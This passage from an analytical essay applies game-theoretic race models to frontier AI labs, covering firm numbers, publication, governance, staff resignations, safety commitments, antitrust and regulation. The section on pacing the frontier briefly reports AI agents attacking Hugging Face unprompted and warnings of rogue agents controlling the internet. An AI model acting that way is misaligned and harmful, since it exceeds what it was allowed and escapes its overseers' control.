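A simplified example with invented numbers produces the same pattern. Firms divide a pool of 12 units equally. Each unit that a firm spends on speed adds 10 percent a year to the rate at which it reaches AGI, and firms discount future payoffs at 10 percent a year. A firm that puts a share *x* of its resources into speed builds an AI that causes doom with probability *x*. The winner gets 100 if its AI is safe, and doom costs every firm 100. If *n* firms all choose the same share, the arrival of AGI is worth

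100(1 − *x*)/*n* − 100*x*

to each of them, because each has one chance in *n* of winning but suffers from any doom.

| Firms | Probability of doom | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Probability of doom if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 73 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 17 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.6% | −8 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 28.1% | −16 | 28.7% |

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, but they all race. After discounting, a firm expects to lose 6 by racing and 19 by stopping alone, because the other three could still cause doom and it could no longer win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. She says a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. Tan's "suicide region" rests on similar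 reasoning, but in this model the number of firms determines whether they are in that region.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the dividing line the critical market size, which is three firms in the example. They find that extra resources make AGI safer when the number of firms is below this size and more dangerous when it is above. Below it, AGI is worth having, so firms hurry partly to enjoy it sooner. Richer firms will get there soon anyway, so they have less reason to hurry and put more into safety. Above it, each firm would like AGI to come later, but if its rivals are rich, its own restraint hardly delays AGI, so it holds back less. Extra resources make AGI arrive sooner in both cases.

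In this example, resources have a small effect on the risk, smaller than that of the number of firms. Even unlimited resources would only lower the risk to 20 percent with two firms and raise it to 27 percent with four.

### Labs that bring their own chips

A new AI lab may add to the total supply of compute, since its investors may buy chips that nobody would otherwise have bought. In Gan's model, each lab has its own compute, and adding a lab leaves the others' compute unchanged. The racing hurdle is again the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay.

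| Labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend 50 percent, so only the differences between the rows are results. The 95 percent is a ceiling because safety always gets the other 5 percent. Each added lab raises the hurdle in two ways. It adds a rival from which a lab can take the prize, and it reduces the share of the total danger that each lab counts as its own, from a half with two labs to a third with three and a quarter with four.

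That second effect depends on assuming that the industry's total danger stays the same when another lab joins at the same research share. When Gan instead has each lab add a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. It falls after the third lab because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs can win in total. A fourth lab could therefore make each of the others slightly more patient. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations because one more lab can cause a catastrophe.

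Both models therefore imply that fewer labs would be better, but they leave out other reasons for wanting several. *Should there be just one western AGI project* warns that merging the projects would concentrate power, tie AI development more closely to the US government and give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. It also raises the possibility that a merger, while reducing the number of racers, would lead China to speed up.

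### If labs published everything at once

Gan finds that labs could slow down without merging if every lab published its capability findings immediately. They would all then work from the same frontier and finish together, so extra research could not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication would also make each lab take into account all the danger it adds. With three labs, a lab that keeps its findings private gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the added danger. If it publishes, its research moves the shared finishing date only a third as much as the same effort by all three labs would. Its benefit shrinks in the same proportion as its share of the danger, so it would weigh the two as the whole industry would and choose the slow pace of the common rule.

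This seems odd, since researchers usually make faster progress when they can read each other's work. Gan assumes that pooling has no such effect, but the result would hold without that assumption. If shared findings made research more productive, labs in the model would reach the same slow pace with less compute, because none of them would gain from going faster.

Real releases differ from this ideal in ways that give labs a reason to race again. A delay before publication gives a lab a head start. In Gan's calibration, a three-month lead over two rivals tied with each other raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent. Labs also keep some research private, and a lab could regain a lead by holding back a single important finding. Foreign rivals could use the published findings without publishing their own.

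Open-weight models are further still from what Gan describes. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. The weights of a finished model do not reveal how its developer trained it or what the developer has learned since, so a lab can release one model while it races to build the next. Gan also counts only the danger that a lab loses control of its AI, but open weights add the danger that someone downloads a model to do harm.

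### Going first and having influence

The labs in both models start equal and stay equal. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also starts with two identical firms, but they become unequal if one launches first. Each firm can launch its AI now, or test it and launch later. If a firm launches alone and its AI proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. If the AI proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

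Suppose a safe AI earns a firm 100 in each of two periods if the firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe AI costs it 300 in liability. The AI has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, so launching it untested loses 20 on average in the first period. Tests always find the fault, and a firm that launches first keeps 80 percent of the market. Each firm's expected earnings then depend on whether the two firms' AIs fail independently or always share the same fault.

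| | Independent risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms test | 45.5 | 35 |
| It launches, rival tests | 40.2 | 36 |
| Both firms launch | 35.5 | 25 |
| It tests, rival launches | 30.8 | 14 |

The game is a stag hunt when the two AIs' risks are independent. A firm should test if it is at least 47 percent confident that its rival will test too. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad equilibrium, in which both launch, to the fear of missing out. When the risks are identical, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A head start helps only when both AIs are safe, because otherwise there is no rival to keep out of the market, and two AIs with the same risks are more likely to both be safe. Developers build many AI systems with similar methods or on the same underlying models, so these systems' risks probably overlap.

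The same overlap can make firms wait too long. If two firms have identical AIs, one firm's launch shows the other whether its own AI is safe. If the first firm kept only 60 percent of the market, it would earn 22 by launching alone and the firm that followed would earn 28, so each would prefer the other to take the risk of launching first. Choi and colleagues find that when internal tests are poor, firms may then launch less in the first period than would maximise their joint profit. They assume that firms can always withdraw an unsafe AI, so the model fits a faulty product better than an AI that its developer can no longer control.

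Labs may also differ in how many others compete with them and copy them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the earlier race with a finish line on networks, where each developer races against its neighbours and tends to copy those who earn more. On a grid where each developer has four or eight neighbours, the results are nearly the same as when every developer can race every other. On a scale-free network, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, Unsafe development is less common at almost every level of speed and risk.

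One likely reason is that a well-connected developer ends up competing against rivals that have copied it. If Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones and run a 50 percent risk of a setback, then, ignoring round income, a developer with 20 Safe rivals earns 20 half-prizes by being Safe and 30 by being Unsafe. Once the rivals have copied it, a Safe developer still earns 20, but an Unsafe one earns only 15 and is no longer worth copying.

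The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole population by concentrating on a few well-connected members. This is more plausible for the many companies that build AI products than for the handful of frontier labs. Nearly all the frontier labs compete with each other, which is close to the case in which the network makes no difference.

### Who decides inside a lab

Treating a lab as one player is most realistic when one person controls it, as Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Other labs divide control. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company but can elect some of its directors. OpenAI began as a non-profit, whose board kept control when the company took on investors.

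In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered them jobs. Many of the staff stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make their decision last. This does not prove that investors overruled caution, because the board did not say it was acting over safety.

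Some financial interests are easy to add to a race game. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owned about 14 percent of it in early 2025. In the private race, an always-Unsafe player takes 53.6 from an always-Safe rival over nine rounds. A player that owned 14 percent of the rival would bear 14 percent of that loss, so it would stop gaining from Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 45 percent instead of 51.5. At a risk of 10 percent, it would choose Safe only if it owned at least 94 percent of the rival. A stake the size of Google's therefore changes a player's choice only when the risk is already near the level at which the player would switch to Safe.

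Computing bills can instead give a lab's owners a reason to prefer Unsafe. Labs commit to paying for data centres years before they know what their models will earn. Suppose one player in the private race owes 60 at the end, and its owners can lose no more than the company itself. If both players are Safe, each earns 59, and the indebted player's share all goes to its creditors. If the indebted player is always Unsafe against a Safe rival, and the maximum risk is 90 percent, it has a 10 percent chance of keeping 121.6. Its owners then expect 6.2 after the debt is paid, so they prefer Unsafe, even though it lowers the company's expected earnings before debt from 59 to 12.2.

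The timing of pay has a similar effect. Suppose an executive's pay is proportional to the company's earnings, and a setback cannot reduce the part already paid out. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the executive gains from Unsafe play against a Safe rival if more than 43 percent of the pay is protected in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A public market makes it easier for staff and early investors to sell before a danger becomes visible. Buyers who understood the danger would pay less, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

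### Staff who leave and staff who stay

The researcher in that report, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked for three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

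Coxon's account supports the idea of a race more as a forecast than as an observation. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to if the pressure continued. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. In the earlier models' terms, staff may overestimate how likely a rival is to race, and a lab that makes this mistake will race when it could have waited.

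*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon's warning was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disputed, but he also set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (CBS News) reports that Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down, and warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might control the internet within as few as six months. Amodei agrees about the danger and still builds, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict for a crowded race, but the same behaviour would also fit a leader who expects large profits or who believes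 that Anthropic will build AI more safely than its rivals.

David Robinson had a different complaint about OpenAI. After three and a half years there, he wrote that he was among its longest-serving employees and that its failures were growing in scale as its systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny). According to The News International, he wanted frontier labs to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI's reply does not settle the disagreement, because a company can constantly improve its safeguards and still rely on trial and error, which Robinson objected to.

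On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who chairs the International AI Safety Report, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or try to change it from within, and if its strongest critics leave first, it loses the people most likely to change it.

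Suppose a lab of 100 researchers delays a launch whenever at least 30 percent of them object, and 32 do. If five of the objectors resign, 27 of the remaining 95 object, or 28 percent, and the launch goes ahead. But if the resignations lead two colleagues to object, the share is 31 percent and the lab delays. The lab may then replace the five with people who worry less, since worried researchers have a reason not to apply.

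The effect of a departure on a lab also depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic lost a little speed. Robinson wrote safety reports, so OpenAI lost experience in checking its models. If many researchers like Coxon left one lab, a less careful rival might take the lead. That problem would be smaller if they left every lab at once, as Bengio's advice implies, but the labs could still hire others.

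Resigning can also be a way to speak out. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with them, said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown days after the resignation. The timing does not prove that Coxon caused either statement, since Sanders had already called for regulation and Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. The public reaction is much easier to see than any change in how the labs test their models.

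Staff can speak up without leaving. In late July 2026, employees of frontier labs organised the letter *Pacing the Frontier* with help from two non-profits, and Scott reports that it drew more than 1,300 signatures. Hubinger criticised his employer's readiness in public and kept his job. But a company decides how much criticism to accept. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No report connects those dismissals to Robinson's departure or establishes that the three were fired for their views, but other employees may still become more cautious about what they disclose.

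Employees may have more influence when they threaten to leave than when they actually leave. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got the board's decision to fire Sam Altman reversed without having to quit, and they kept their influence afterwards. Their threat worked because nearly everyone joined it. A small group of safety researchers could not stop a company in the same way unless they had skills it could not replace.

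### What one payoff can hold

A race game can include many of these interests without adding players. A stake in a rival adds part of the rival's earnings to a lab's payoff. Debt subtracts the earnings that go to creditors, and the expected loss of staff lowers the payoff from cutting corners. If the groups inside a company always compromise by giving each group's gains a fixed weight, the weighted total can serve as the lab's single payoff, though it may differ from the company's profit, as the examples with debt and executive pay show.

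That stops working if the outcome depends on how the decision is made. Suppose three equal blocs of directors must choose whether to launch a model now, test it for another month, or keep it for internal use.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' directors | Launch | Test | Keep internal |
| Safety-minded directors | Test | Keep internal | Launch |
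| Founders | Keep internal | Launch | Test |

The founders think that another month of tests would reveal little and that the model is most useful for building its successor. Different majorities of the board now prefer launching to testing, testing to keeping the model internal, and keeping it internal to launching. No single payoff could rank the options this way, because each would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first. If the board votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, whoever sets the order can determine the result. A rival's model could then change the lab's choice by changing which vote comes first, even if every director's preferences stayed the same.

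Control of a lab can also shift during the race. If a funding round gives investors more board seats, or staff threaten to leave, the weights on each group's interests in the lab's payoff change. A modeller could give the lab a different payoff after the change, but would need a theory of what shifts control between groups. If poor results strengthen the investors, a lab that falls behind could become less careful even though nobody's goals have changed.

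Differences in what people inside a lab know are even harder to include in a race game. Each player in the game knows everything its company knows, but in a real lab an engineer may find a fault and fail to convince the person who approves the launch. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a formal model to show that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A manager can easily see whether a team met its launch date, but not whether its tests prevented an accident. A lab that pays large bonuses for launches may therefore get less careful testing than its own directors want, and removing its rivals would not fix this unless the bonuses also changed.

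## Communication, promises and agreements between labs

Players in the private race see each other's moves but cannot talk. The heads of frontier labs do talk, often in public, and the effect of a statement depends on the penalty for breaking it. If a lab says "we will play Safe" and loses nothing by then playing Unsafe, economists call the statement cheap talk. The statement becomes a commitment if the lab also accepts a penalty for playing Unsafe, such as forfeiting a deposit. A conditional commitment takes effect only if the lab's rivals make the same one.

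### When talk is enough

If two players choose between always Safe and always Unsafe for nine rounds, the game is a stag hunt at a maximum risk of 60 percent. If player A announces that it will play Safe and B believes it, B does best to play Safe too, with a payoff of 59 rather than 48.6, and A then has no reason to break its word. B only has to be 68 percent confident that A will play Safe, and talking might make B that confident.

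The announcement doesn't show that A will play Safe, though. As the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, a player who means to defect in such a game still wants the other to cooperate. A would make the same announcement if it planned to play Unsafe, because it would then earn 48.6 against a Safe rival and only 27.2 against an Unsafe one. In practice, people tend to believe each other anyway. In a 1992 laboratory experiment by Russell Cooper and three co-workers, pairs playing a stag hunt almost never reached the better equilibrium without communicating. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan and about nine times in ten when both could.

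At a maximum risk of 30 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if B is certain that A will play Safe, B earns 85.1 by playing Unsafe and 59 by playing Safe. A promise from A therefore gives B no reason to play Safe, and theory predicts that talk will fail. Here too, people cooperate more than theory predicts. David Sally's 1995 review of three decades of experiments found that cooperation in such dilemmas was roughly 40 percentage points higher when people could talk first. It is unclear how far this applies to companies, whose managers answer to investors and may leave before they have to keep the promise.

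At 10 percent the game is a Deadlock, so the players have nothing to agree on.

### Promises with a penalty

A penalty for breaking a promise can keep players Safe when communication alone does not. At a risk of 30 percent, a player gains 26.1 by playing Unsafe instead of Safe if the rival is Safe, and 42.2 if the rival is Unsafe. If both have promised to be Safe, a penalty above 26.1 is enough as long as each trusts the other, and a penalty above 42.2 makes Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalties must be twice as large.

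Neither player would make this promise alone, because its rival would then play Unsafe and the player that made the promise would earn 5.4 instead of 47.6. A conditional commitment, which binds a player only if its rival also signs, removes that danger. Both players earn 59 if the rival signs and still earn 47.6 if it refuses.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds promises of this kind to the earlier race with a finish line. Developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to be Safe. Their peers or a government sanction only those who sign the agreement and then break it.

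The advantage over punishing all Unsafe work appears when the risk is low. Suppose the prize is very large, Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and payoffs are measured in half-prizes, where a half-prize won earlier is worth proportionally more.

| Payoff to each developer | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Both Unsafe | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe against Safe, no sanction | 2.4 | 1.5 |

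When the risk is 50 percent, both developers gain by signing, and a sanction that slows a cheat enough to lose the race removes the payoff of 1.5 it could otherwise get by cheating. When the risk is 20 percent, both prefer not to sign, and each gets 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get if a regulator punished all Unsafe work. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues conclude that voluntary but enforceable commitments give good results at every level of risk in such a race.

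Like the earlier case for leaving low-risk developers alone, this holds only if the setback harms no one but the developer. The model also assumes that someone can detect a breach and is willing to punish it.

### Promising to share the winnings

Labs could also make winning less valuable by agreeing to a windfall clause, a promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which each lab trades safety for speed and enmity measures how much it minds losing to a rival.

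Suppose two labs regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and both can see the two labs' capabilities, which range from 0 to 1. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 67 percent. Now suppose a clause makes the winner give away half of a prize worth 1, and both labs value donated money at 80 percent of money they keep. Winning is then worth 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9. Losing is worth 0.4, because the loser values the donation too. The gap between winning and losing is therefore 0.5, or 56 percent of the winner's payoff, instead of 100 percent without the clause.

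With an enmity of 0.56 instead of 1, the model gives a 45 percent risk of disaster. Each lab's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36 despite the donation, because disaster is less likely to destroy the prize. If the winner gave everything away, neither lab would have any reason to skimp on safety, and the risk would be zero.

An agreement to give away half the money works only if the labs care about the causes that receive it. If they valued donated money at 10 percent of the money they kept, the agreement would barely reduce the risk, to 63 percent, and would lower each lab's payoff to 0.11, so they would refuse to sign.

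A lab might also prefer not to sign the clause, so that it can benefit from its rivals' greater care and keep all its winnings. Bova and colleagues prevent this by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. They find that labs gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Enforcing the clause is harder, since a lab that had made enough money to trigger it might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

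OpenAI once made a related promise unilaterally. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In its 2025 restructuring it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit an ordinary shareholding instead.

### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing labs binds itself to a slower pace and the others respond as they like. The baseline race has 50 percent research and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

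| Research by the restrained lab | Research by each rival | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The top row shows the pace set by the common rule. A lab that adopts this pace alone achieves 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of that comes from the lab's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

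The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one lab out of contention, each of the other two has almost a half chance of winning the prize, up from a third. A month's head start then adds about 2.3 percent to what a rival expects to have at the end, compared with 2.5 percent with all three competing. But this result depends on the prize being three times as large as the business each lab keeps anyway. If the prize were only half as large as that business, rivals would have slightly more reason to hurry, because a month's lead shifts the odds more in a close two-way contest.

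Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's credible commitment to safety makes its rivals slow down. The same happens in the invented example with 12 units of resources, where two firms each put 21.9 percent of their resources into speed. If one commits to 10 percent, the other's best response is 19.1 percent, and the probability of doom falls from 21.9 to 16 percent. However, the committed firm's expected payoff also falls, from 12.4 to 9.5. A smaller commitment, to 19 percent, would instead raise its payoff to 12.8, because its rival would slow a little in response. A lab may therefore gain by committing to slow down slightly, but not by as much as safety would require.

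Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks restraint can also spread through hiring, which neither model includes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few conversations, he reports, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to a safety standard that is still far too low.

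### What the labs have promised

The labs' public commitments of 2025 and 2026 mostly lack the penalties that make promises work in the models.

| Commitment | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | If a lab breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Each lab, by its own policy | Tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities | Mostly the lab's own staff | Criticism and, since January 2026, penalties under California law |
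| Evaluator pledge, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | Criticism |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six US companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, where used | No legal penalty |
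| Cryptography statement, 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Withholding their methods and switching to newer encryption early | Outsiders can check part of the switch | No stated penalty |

#### Safety frameworks

Several of the frameworks let a lab weaken its commitments if its rivals are less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, and must announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 makes adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without them, provided that Anthropic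 acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic had also promised to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Time magazine.

A lab that may drop its safety promise when a rival's safeguards are worse plays like the Safe opener in the private race, which is careful until its rival is not. This exit protects a lab from being the only careful one, but a single careless developer can then release all the others from their promises. Each lab also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are worse.

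#### The call to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every lab, common standards and speed limits among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

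Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was to let outside evaluators monitor its pace, and did not promise to slow down. Starting with monitoring makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can hold each other to a safe pace only if they soon learn of a breach. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic had begun working with them by November.

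Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would match the evaluator pledge. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing, which makes his reply cheap talk. OpenAI's promise has already been tested by a complaint from Apollo Research that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access. OpenAI faced bad publicity but no penalty set in advance.

#### The White House Accord

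Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Each committed to having internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and the Free Press Journal reports that they are only "morally binding" in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

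The Accord sets no limit on speed, and the companies need not publish their audit results. Gan uses the racing model to estimate how much such an agreement could achieve if the audits led labs to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would feel safer and race harder. They would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the probability would be 4 percent. The estimate does not include the chance that auditors would catch a dangerous model before its release, which is the more direct way for the Accord to help.

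#### The Paris Call and the cryptography statement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories' promise to share alerts may still be useful, because a lab that hears about a rival's accident can check its own models for the same fault. But the promise does little to slow a race, since a lab that keeps it loses hardly any speed, and Google and Meta, two of the main competitors, are not bound by it.

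On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first, are withholding their methods, and will move to newer encryption standards by mid-2027. These promises may be easier to keep than one about speed, because both companies depend on the same internet and each would endanger itself by publishing an attack. Announcing the findings together also avoided a contest for the credit. The two labs may therefore have been in a situation closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma, where they needed little more than communication to cooperate.

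### Whether competition law allows an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab can slow down on its own without breaking this law, but an agreement between labs to slow down might break it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The consumers want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

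The consumers rely on the companies' public statements, not leaked emails, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

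The lawsuit shows a conflict between competition law and game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, the most useful promise is conditional, such as "we will slow down if you do", but to a competition lawyer that sounds like an offer to a rival. An unconditional promise carries less legal risk but is also less effective.

The players' payoffs alone are not enough to distinguish a safety agreement from a price-fixing cartel, because a cartel is a prisoner's dilemma too. Each member gains by undercutting the others, but all of them do better if nobody does. The two differ in how they affect people outside the game. A cartel raises prices for its customers, while a safety agreement may protect the public from a disaster, although it also delays better AI for customers. US courts are reluctant to weigh such benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban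 on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

Defenders of cooperation reply that the law already allows some of it. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their effects on competition instead of banning them outright, and argues that safety standards differ from agreements on price or output. This argument is strongest for talks about how to test a model. A limit on how fast models improve is harder to defend, because labs compete partly on quality.

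*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, reports the views of a panel of unnamed competition experts. Most opposed a special antitrust exemption, and one recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common view was that the authorities should instead give guidance, for example through letters telling companies in advance whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan. The labs would need other arrangements in Europe because, as Constantin points out, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

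### Whether an agreement protects the leaders

Critics also suspect that the labs calling for a slowdown want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, compares the proposal to a moat around the companies already at the frontier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

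The models partly support this suspicion. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. If all three slow down and the lead stays at a year, the leader keeps that chance and becomes less likely to lose everything in a catastrophe. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that labs could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

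A rule that benefits the leader can also protect the public, so the leader's motive does not show that the rule is bad. The design of the rule matters more. If labs agree to grow equally fast, their ranking stays the same. If they agree on a ceiling that rises as safety improves, the leader has to wait at the ceiling while its rivals catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Small developers could be exempt from the cost of resident evaluators until their models reach a dangerous level of capability. A leader that accepted these terms would give up part of its lead, which would be better evidence of its sincerity than an essay.

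Fair terms would not settle Karpf's other question, whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei partly addresses it in his November essay. He now proposes that Congress legally require embedded evaluators and limits on speed, so that the labs would no longer be free to drop them.

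## Regulation as a change to the game

A government can change the payoffs of every lab it can regulate, whereas voluntary promises bind only the labs that make them. Different kinds of rules change different parts of the private race. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player facing a rival that always plays Safe has an expected payoff of 109.4 from always playing Unsafe and 59 from always playing Safe. The table shows what each rule would have to do to make Safe the better choice.

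| Rule | What it changes | What it takes at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Lowers the payoff of Unsafe | An expected fine above 50.4 |
| Audit | Raises the chance of being caught | With a fine of 100.8, a chance above 50% |
| Speed limit | Removes the extra half step | Not enough alone, but cuts the gain from Unsafe to 2.2 |
| Subsidy | Pays for Safe | More than 50.4 for staying Safe throughout |
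| Liability | Charges the lab for harm to outsiders | Harm above 504 per setback, if the lab can pay |
| Disclosure | Changes what players know about each other | No effect, since Unsafe pays whatever the rival does |

### How large a fine has to be

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the probability that a regulator catches the player. To make Safe the better choice, it has to exceed 50.4 (109.4 − 59) if the rival is Safe and 55.8 if the rival is Unsafe. If it falls between those two figures, the race is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice.

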